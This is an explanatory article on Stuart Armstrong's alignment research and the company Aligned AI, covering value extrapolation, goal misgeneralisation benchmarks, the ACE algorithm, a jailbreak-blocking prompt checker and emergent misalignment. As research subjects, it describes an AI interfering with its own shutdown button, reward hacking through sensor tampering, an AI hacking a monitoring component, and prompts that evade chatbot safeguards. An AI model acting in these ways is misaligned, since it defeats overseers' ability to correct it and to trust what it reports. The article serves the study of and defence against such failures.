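Armstrong now thought that his earlier methods had failed for a common reason. Each worked in the setting its designers had in mind and broke down outside it. One example was attainable utility preservation, a low-impact method from Alex Turner and colleagues, which limits how much an AI changes its ability to achieve a range of other goals. In typical situations, this limits the AI's power and its side effects. In more general situations, the measure no longer tracks either one, so an AI can satisfy the formula and still gain power. In Armstrong's terms, the concepts "power" and "side effect" have splintered. If an AI could extend those two concepts properly,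 low impact would work without a full account of human values.

Armstrong made a similar argument about corrigibility. He wrote in a forum comment that, after much work on the subject, he believed corrigibility "can't be implemented in a value agnostic way" and needs a subset of human values to make sense. He also believed, much less firmly, that it needs so many of those values that achieving it would almost amount to solving alignment. On AXRP he described corrigibility as the concept of a "well-intentioned assistant" extended to a superhuman level. Human assistants provide examples to start from, so this is a problem for concept extrapolation.

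His objection to indifference methods was more technical. A Bayesian agent has fixed goals, and evidence changes only its beliefs. If it is unsure what people want, it can learn more without abandoning its goals. Indifference methods change the goals themselves, and Armstrong told Filan that such methods, including his own, are "intrinsically non-Bayesian". He said that many theorems show how agents go wrong when they depart from Bayesian behaviour. One example is the agent that builds an arm to press its own shutdown button after bad news. He wanted value extrapolation to look, in retrospect, like an agent gradually finding out what its goal had been all along, but he had no proof that he could achieve this.

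In 2026 Armstrong wrote that the early ideas of oracles, low impact and indifference "kind of work" but are very limited. For example, an AI that is indifferent to its off button has no reason to look after it, and might melt it down to make a coin.

### What imperfect methods can do

Armstrong compared the usual view of alignment to a dam, with the AI's power as the water rising behind it. On this view, partial methods might seem pointless because almost every method breaks somewhere. A method that works in one environment fails in the next, when the AI has become more capable, and adding a second flawed method hardly helps. For example, designers might give an AI a goal that leaves out parts of human flourishing and also confine it to a text channel. An AI clever enough to exploit the goal and break out of the channel can probably get round both together.

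In a post written after the company's launch, he argued that concept extrapolation changes this. It aims to keep the AI's goal safe each time the AI moves to a new environment. A technique that handles an early transition may also handle the millionth, just as Bayes' theorem can be shown in a simple diagram and still holds in very complicated cases. Two partial techniques can also succeed together where each fails alone. For example, one moral principle might be that a good thing for two beings is worth twice as much as the same thing for one, and another that a human's happiness is worth ten times a dog's. Neither is enough on its own to compare the happiness of two humans with 19 times that happiness for one dog. Together they favour the humans by 20 to 19.

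This is a good reason to study partial methods, but it doesn't make them safe, because small risks add up over many transitions. If each of a million transitions had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would survive all of them only about 37 per cent of the time. The argument also depends on techniques that keep working as the AI becomes more capable, and the dam comparison implies that they won't. Armstrong said he was describing a difference between the two approaches, and was not arguing in that post that concept extrapolation was even useful. He added that an AI would try to hack any separate component that detected a change of environment, so the method has to be part of how the AI learns.

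### What readers doubted

Several readers of the founding announcement asked what was new. A commenter called shminux thought that extrapolating human values was the same as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they were smarter, knew more and had more self-control. Armstrong replied that Yudkowsky's proposal extrapolates the person and then adopts whatever values that idealised person would have. He had criticised it because idealising people might have terrible results. Value extrapolation, by contrast, extends features and concepts from one model of the world to another, and an AI could begin doing that without knowing that humans exist.

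During the March session he said his approach had already changed the aim of AI safety. Researchers had wanted to match an AI to an idealised form of people's real values, whereas he wanted to "have an AI construct values that are reasonable extensions of human values". Someone worried about preserving values that people had formed under scarcity or abuse. He replied that hospitality may have begun as a way to make trade possible in low-trust societies, but that people came to value it for its own sake, and that its origin is no reason to discard it.

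This reply shows that the two proposals differ, but it doesn't explain how an AI should choose among several reasonable extensions. One option Armstrong listed on AXRP was to idealise human feedback in ways that people would accept as idealisation, which brings back part of Yudkowsky's problem.

A reader who had followed Armstrong's work for years voted the announcement down because it didn't explain why he thought the problem was solvable, and asked him what had convinced him. Armstrong gave two reasons. The problem felt central, so progress on it would be progress on alignment in general, and a single error would not make all the work useless. He and his colleagues had also generated some key concepts, which suggested that the problem was ripe. The reader's complaint was fair in February 2022. The first reason explains only why the work would be worth doing. The second is weak evidence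 that the problem could be solved, because the concepts described it but had not yet produced a method.

Another commenter, Jack, asked how anyone would know value extrapolation had been solved. Armstrong first said they would know from the algorithm's inner workings and from theorems about it, not from its behaviour alone. When Jack asked what the inner workings should look like, Armstrong compared the question to asking in 1968 how NASA would know it had solved the moon landing. NASA could point to the physics of its lander, its plans for likely contingencies, and related problems it had solved, such as reaching the moon and separating and rejoining modules. For value extrapolation, Armstrong wanted success wherever people could test it fully, for example an AI that runs a school well from a list of moral principles. He also wanted good models of extreme situations, a much better theory,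 failed attempts to break the method, and inspections of the AI's internals that found what researchers expected.

Jack answered that alignment researchers already wanted most of this. Real progress on the theory and on extreme situations would be new, but to him that seemed about as hard as understanding how machine learning generalises at all. Armstrong agreed that the list wasn't novel. His answer describes sensible grounds for confidence, but the comparison with NASA fails when it comes to the goal. Everyone knew what a successful landing was, whereas nobody has a similar test for whether an AI has extended "flourishing" correctly to a world unlike this one.

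The announcement had also cited humans as evidence, since they have shown some skill at extending their values. One commenter objected that people do this among many others of similar power, where cooperation benefits them and those who go badly wrong usually lose their influence before they can do the worst damage. The commenter argued that a powerful AI would face no such checks. Armstrong conceded most of this and said he put little weight on the intuition except as something to investigate, including whether the social conditions could be replicated.

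He still used historical examples on AXRP. His favourite was the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which went against what the writers had intended but followed from what they had written. He acknowledged that other extensions fail, and that there is no "true essence of human value" to guarantee success. These cases show that some values can be extended well, but not how often this happens, because the people judging the results hold the values that won.

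### Filan's blockchain

Filan raised the more general difficulty that the world is always different in some way from what an AI has seen. For example, the blockchain, which records Bitcoin transactions, grows almost every day. Suppose Filan has always wanted a high bank balance. An AI could infer that he always will, or that he will want a low one once the blockchain reaches a certain length. Both inferences fit everything he has done. If every new feature of the world allows such a reversal, any value can be extended in endless ways.

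Armstrong accepted that splintering happens constantly and that the space of possible extensions is huge and growing, but he denied that this is true of the acceptable ones. At first he suggested that an AI could take a conservative mix of the candidates, giving each diminishing returns. This works when values merely compete. For example, no one knows how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most answers lead to a world with both people and art. Filan pointed out that the approach fails when one candidate is the exact opposite of another, because the two don't overlap. Armstrong conceded the point and called the conservative mix a placeholder.

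He then argued that strange candidates would cancel out, since for every one in which a person suddenly cares about the opposite, there is another in which they care twice as much. Filan replied that a value and its opposite average to zero, which would leave the AI indifferent to everything. The arithmetic supports Filan. If a person's concern for human life has strength v, candidates of 0 and 2v average to v, but −v and 2v average to v/2. Cancelling restores the old value only if the AI already treats v as the centre of the possibilities, and Filan was asking what justifies treating it that way.

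Armstrong's better answer was that this is the ordinary problem of induction. Nobody can prove that the laws of physics won't reverse tomorrow, and scientists ignore the possibility unless something points to it. A real reversal in someone's preferences should leave traces, such as remarks about cashing out on a certain date. Human values don't generally flip without a reason, and people say they wouldn't want theirs to. He acknowledged that treating such statements as evidence requires a normative assumption, as his impossibility result had shown.

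Filan kept asking how a programmer would write this down. Armstrong suggested scoring each candidate on criteria such as simplicity, the absence of sudden reversals, and agreement with the preferences people want to have, then choosing the one with the best total. He was willing to add some criteria by hand. He gave 40 per cent odds that some formula could define wireheading clearly enough to exclude it. The reward signal is a small, simple part of the universe, while the intended goal concerns a much larger part. He hoped a formula could express this difference without mentioning human values.

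These replies refute the claim that endless new features make extrapolation impossible, but they don't explain how an AI would recognise the features that matter. Filan had contrasted the blockchain with a change that switched off everyone's consciousness, and Armstrong said that people can easily see which of the two is relevant. The AI would have to get that judgement from people, through data about their preferences or criteria that programmers build in.

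He complained that people wrongly thought he expected it to come from constantly asking humans questions. He saw asking a human as a "practical stopgap" for current systems. He thought the harder problem was making sure that the AI's candidate interpretations included the right one, since most machine-learning systems produce only one interpretation.

### Why a company

When Sawyer, a participant in the March session, asked why Aligned AI was not a charity, Gorman recalled a conversation she used to have with Armstrong before the company existed. She would ask him how alignment research would get into the AIs that people were building, and he would say that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar laboratories would build it in. Then she would ask, "But what about everybody else?" They founded Aligned AI in response to that question. She also hoped to recruit talented people who would otherwise take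 well-paid jobs elsewhere and donate part of their salaries.

Aligned AI planned to spread alignment methods widely before anyone developed an AI with human-level general abilities, starting with "alignment as a service" for more limited systems. Armstrong thought value extrapolation would be useful for limited systems as well as powerful ones, because ordinary companies want algorithms that don't misbehave in new situations and that ask for guidance when an instruction is ambiguous. Sawyer wondered whether anybody would pay for this unless regulation required it. Gorman compared the product to the design software that engineers use for skyscrapers and bridges, which they would buy even if no law required it because they want their structures to be safe. Companies also want to avoid bad publicity and legal settlements.

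Some commenters said alignment would be easier to sell as part of a package that also covered bias and privacy, or through a partner that already sold one, and the company agreed. Another feared that immediate deployment problems would distract the company from the dangers specific to advanced AI. The comparison with design software also assumes a finished product. When one reader asked which AIs the company could already align, and whether it could align a language model with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), Armstrong told the reader to contact Gorman. Gorman said they were starting with research into the principles.

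Four years later, in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) defended the commercial route on nearly opposite grounds. He had come to expect that a solution would also make AIs more capable, and so might be dangerous to publish. A company can keep its research private or license it only to organisations it trusts. In 2022 the reason for having a company was to get alignment methods to everybody, which a company cannot do if it holds back its best method for safety.

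## What Aligned AI built and what its tests showed

Aligned AI's first public test was a set of pictures of faces. Each picture shows someone smiling or not smiling, with the word HAPPY or SAD across it. In the labelled pictures, the expression and the word always match. Suppose an image classifier is trained on these and then given a smiling face marked SAD. The right answer is "happy" if its designers wanted it to detect emotions and "sad" if they wanted it to read text. The labels fit both aims, so they don't show which one the designers had in mind.

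The company released the pictures in 2022 as HappyFaces and explained them in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. An ordinary classifier learns one rule, probably the one about the text, because the letters are more prominent than the expression. To do well on HappyFaces, a system has to produce one classifier for the word and another for the expression. A person can then use a single conflicting picture to say which classifier is right. The benchmark gave machine-learning researchers a small, measurable version of the problem that Armstrong's 2020 essay on splintering had left open.

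The system also gets a second, unlabelled collection of pictures, which determines which features it can separate. Many rules fit the labelled pictures, and the system can distinguish the word from the expression only because the two conflict in some of the unlabelled ones. If the word and the expression had always matched there and something else had varied, such as the lighting, a method that looks for disagreement would have had no evidence that they were different features.

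The benchmark's mix rate is the share of pictures in which the word and the expression conflict. A method is better if it works at a lower mix rate, and the company's eventual aim was to detect the ambiguity from a single picture. Scores up to 75 per cent mean little, because a system can average 75 per cent while using the same rule for both tasks. If it reads the word perfectly and half the test pictures conflict, it gets 100 per cent on the word and 50 per cent on the expression.

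The closest existing method was DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) presented in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. DivDis gives one network several output heads. All of them must get the labelled pictures right, while a penalty pushes their answers on the unlabelled pictures towards statistical independence, so that one head's answer reveals little about another's. A few labels from the new setting then identify the best head. By the paper's formula, choosing between two heads whose error rates differ by 50 percentage points takes about 35 randomly chosen labels for 95 per cent confidence. HappyFaces needs only one label, because the person sees a picture on which the two candidates disagree.

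The DivDis penalty works best at a mix rate of around 50 per cent, because two independent yes-or-no features, each true half the time, disagree in half the cases. If the word and the expression conflict in only one picture in ten, they are still strongly correlated, and the penalty pushes the heads away from the features they should learn. Aligned AI therefore tuned a version of its own method for low mix rates.

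One reader thought HappyFaces was a clustering problem. A program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, match two of them to the labelled pictures, and assign the other two both ways, which would give the two classifiers. This would work for two clean features, but the reader suspected that preparing for every possible split would take more than two classifiers. The company answered that HappyFaces was a toy model of monitoring a system in use, and that engineers who knew the subject would still train and supervise it.

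### CoinRun

A classifier that learns the wrong rule only mislabels things, but an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the company's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) on a well-known example of this problem.

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past lava and monsters to a coin, which is the only source of reward. A level ends if the agent hits an obstacle or after 1,000 time-steps. The researchers trained a standard agent for 200 million time-steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going to the right earned the same reward. The researchers then tested the agent on 50,000 other levels, with the coin in random places.

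The standard agent reached the coin in 59.13 per cent of these levels. A simple baseline that only moved right, jumping at random, reached it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin is often on the way. The standard agent probably did better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it ran past the coin and then jumped up and down against the right-hand wall for the rest of the game.

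ACE started with what the agent had learned in training about which situations brought reward. It then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved. It mostly headed right, and saved images from the first 50 time-steps. It received no reward in these levels. It compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A human looked at a high-scoring image for each and chose the coin. The agent then trained on the new levels for 100,000 time-steps, using the chosen function as its reward. A cautious version skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two candidates.

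| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin | Margin over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Move-right baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Cautious ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent. This compares the two agents' margins over the baseline, 16.20 and 3.63. ACE reached the coin in about a fifth more levels than the standard agent. Subtracting the baseline is reasonable, since it removes coins that any agent would pick up in passing, but it makes the ratio depend heavily on the standard agent's small margin. If the baseline had scored one point higher, the same performance by both agents would have counted as a nearly six-fold improvement.

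The agents' behaviour is better evidence that the goal changed. In the level where the standard agent stayed at the wall, the ACE agent jumped back for the coin. In another level, where monsters stood near the coin, the standard agent stayed on the left-hand side, while the ACE agent went straight for the coin and finished before the monsters reached it.

The abstract's claim that ACE "uses no new reward information in the new environment" is true of the cautious agent, but the best agent also had one human answer, a choice that gave it one bit of information about the reward. Armstrong said when he announced the result that the company had methods for making this choice without a human, but the paper left them for later. Both ACE agents also needed data from the test setting, so the method would not help an AI if its first encounter with a new situation was dangerous.

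The 71.70 per cent score is also hard to judge because the paper doesn't include an agent trained with the real coin reward on the altered levels. That comparison would show how much of the remaining 28 per cent comes from a wrong goal and how much from lava and monsters. With 50,000 test levels, chance variation is only about 0.2 points, but the paper gives only one score for each kind of agent, so we can't tell how much results vary between training runs. The test also covered only one game with two candidate goals.

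Rohin Shah and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that varying the coin's position in training also helps. This remedy is simpler than ACE, but designers must realise in advance that the position matters and supply rewards for the varied levels. ACE is more useful when nobody thought of the problem until the system encountered it.

One reader doubted that powerful AIs would need such help. The reader argued that an AI able to do science must be able to notice when two hypotheses fit its evidence and find a way to test them, so it should notice the two possible goals in CoinRun too. But an AI could work out that its designers wanted it to get the coin and still have been trained to go right.

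In 2023, the result was hard to judge mainly because ACE was proprietary. The paper described its inputs and outputs but not the algorithm. Kahn (2023) wrote in Fortune that ACE tests which objective best accounts for the new data, but the new levels contained no rewards, so the data could show that two objectives were possible but not which was right. Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half as many exploratory levels, and that the company hoped eventually to need none.

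### How ACE works

Two years later, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) published *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, which presents a version of the algorithm for classifying images and text. Oliver Daniels, the first author, was at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Aligned AI paid for part of the work and had a patent pending on the method.

As in DivDis, two heads share a network and both learn the labelled data. The difference lies in what happens to the unlabelled data. For each unlabelled picture, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the first and second heads give to "happy". The probability that the first head answers "sad" and the second "happy" is then

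(1 − p₁) · p₂

If p₁ is 0.3 and p₂ is 0.8, this is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. ACE ranks the pictures by this number, takes the top few, and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on them by reducing

−log(1 − p₁) − log p₂

It does the same for pictures on which the heads lean the opposite way, and does not act on the rest. In this way, small accidental differences between the heads can grow into two distinct concepts.

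The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate, which determines how many pictures ACE takes from each batch. With a bound of 10 per cent and a batch of 64 pictures, ACE takes three of each kind. The bound starts at zero and rises during training, so the heads first separate on the clearest cases.

Daniels and colleagues prove that, as long as the bound for each kind of disagreement is no higher than the true rate, the correct pair of concepts achieves the lowest possible loss. For DivDis, this holds only when the concepts are independent in the new data. For D-BAT, a similar method that rewards disagreement on every unlabelled example, it holds only when the concepts always conflict. The proof doesn't rule out other pairs with the same loss, so training may still produce a wrong pair.

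The researchers compared the methods on six datasets in which two concepts agree perfectly in training, varying the mix rate from 10 to 100 per cent. The results mostly followed the theory. With its bound set at 10 per cent, ACE beat the other methods when 10 per cent of cases conflicted, but did worse as conflicts became more common. With the bound at 50 per cent, it beat the other methods at mix rates of 50 per cent and above, but did poorly below that. In each case the researchers used the correct answers to decide which head stood for which concept, so the scores measure whether ACE found the right candidates, and someone would still have to choose between them.

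They also used Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and waterbirds against backgrounds of land or water. In the training data, the background usually, but not always, matches the type of bird. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "worst group" is the accuracy at recognising the bird in the combination of bird and background that the method handles worst.

| Method | Bird | Background | Worst group |
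|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

ACE's lead over DivDis in recognising birds is within the variation between runs. ACE is better at finding the background as a separate concept, but only with the higher bound, so the user has to know or work out roughly how often the concepts conflict. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the bound until the loss on held-out data gets noticeably worse. This gave a very strong signal on artificial pictures and a moderately strong one on real pictures, but they chose the cut-off using the true answers and call it "somewhat ad-hoc".

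An earlier independent study, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), found the same kind of weakness in related methods. It reports that DivDis and D-BAT are highly sensitive to the distribution of the data. ACE improves on them by replacing their fixed assumptions with a setting that the user can adjust, but setting it too high gives poor results.

The test closest to Armstrong's original concerns was about tampering with measurements, which resembles wireheading. A model learns to predict whether sensors will report a good outcome, first from trusted cases and then in a setting where about 10 per cent of cases are false reports of success. It must tell real successes from fake ones. The researchers scored each method by how often it would rank a random real success above a random fake one.

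The best method, which looks for signs of tampering inside the model, scored 0.985 on one set of tasks and 0.961 on the other. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the first set and ranked second on the other, ahead of DivDis on both. ACE used no measurements from the untrusted cases. It also needed no human to choose between its two heads, because the researchers built in the assumption that tampering only makes failures look like successes. When the heads disagree, the one that predicts failure is therefore the one that predicts the real outcome. The language models tested were small, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters.

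Daniels and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit: the heads can learn to disagree about something irrelevant while both still fit the labelled data. This is a practical form of Filan's blockchain objection, since disagreement alone doesn't identify the difference that matters. ACE relies on the data dividing naturally along human concepts, as Armstrong's theory of splintering relied on some extensions of a reward being more natural than others.

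More recently, Brown and Young (2026) studied how training leads to goal misgeneralisation in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. Simple scores for how much an agent valued each object predicted which one it chose more often in about 90 per cent of pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and goals learned in an early stage of training persisted through a later stage that rewarded something else. They could predict much of this from the training history alone. ACE detects an ambiguity after new data arrive, whereas a method like theirs might help designers anticipate it, though it has so far been tested only in mazes.

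### Language models and policy

Aligned AI also worked on language models. In 2022 it released an open-source program that checks a user's prompt before it reaches a chatbot, according to *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, a company press release on the news site Silicon Canals. The company later built EquitAI, which constrains language models to produce text without gender bias, and faAIr, which measures such bias. It won a CogX prize for them in September 2023.

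In January 2025, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues published a stronger version of the prompt checker in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*. A second language model judges several times whether a prompt is dangerous or an attempt to get round a chatbot's safeguards. A "yes" counts twice as much as a "no", so the checker blocks a prompt even if only two of five judgements are "yes". It blocked all 1,045 prompts from a published collection that had already got past the safeguards of leading models. Of 250 ordinary prompts, it wrongly blocked none when it used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one when it used a much smaller model from Meta.

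As the checker, the smaller model blocked 99.8 per cent of a sample of prompts that had got past its safeguards when it was the chatbot. It could evidently recognise these requests as dangerous, but it did not reliably act on this when answering. The tests covered one family of text attacks, and the prompts were not written to fool the checker. The smaller model also missed 2 of 159 undisguised harmful requests. The checker is an extra safeguard that takes little compute, but it doesn't extend a model's values to new situations.

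Later in 2025 the company examined emergent misalignment. Other researchers had found that OpenAI's GPT-4o began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects after further training on insecure computer code. If a single feature inside the model caused this, engineers might be able to measure it and turn it down. Aligned AI repeated the training and came to suspect that it had instead weakened the model's restraints, moving it back towards the predictor of internet text it had been before OpenAI added them. The team asked the original and retrained versions about religion and, after telling them to act drunk, what excited them most. An unmodified GPT-4o judged the retrained model's answers far more likely than the original's to have come from a human.

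One of the original researchers replied that their paper had already shown the retrained models were less coherent. Aligned AI had not compared them with control models, including one trained on secure code, which this researcher considered the important comparison. In its own account, Aligned AI conceded that the secure-code model had also lost coherence without becoming misaligned, and that a similar effect from training on numbers with sinister associations did not fit its explanation. Lost inhibitions may explain some of the strange answers, but the experiment doesn't show why insecure code has this effect and secure code does not.

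In the company's policy work, Gorman, Armstrong and Matija Franklin of University College London argued that the European Union's draft AI Act should cover more of the ways an AI can manipulate people.

### The company's later history

Aligned AI remained small. Kahn reported in September 2023 that it had raised $730,000 from early investors at a valuation of $24 million. Gorman was then chief executive and Armstrong chief technology officer. Companies House's *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)*, in the UK company register, shows that the company was incorporated on 13 December 2021 and listed it as active in spring 2024. Armstrong and Gorman still gave it as their affiliation in the ACE paper of September 2025, and the company was posting on Bluesky that November.

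By August 2026 Armstrong was proposing a small new research team, funded by investment or grants. He had not decided whether it would be a research organisation or a company, but said it would build partly on research done at Aligned AI. He did not say that he had left Aligned AI or that it had closed. It is unclear whether the company is still operating in late 2026 or whether he still has a role there.
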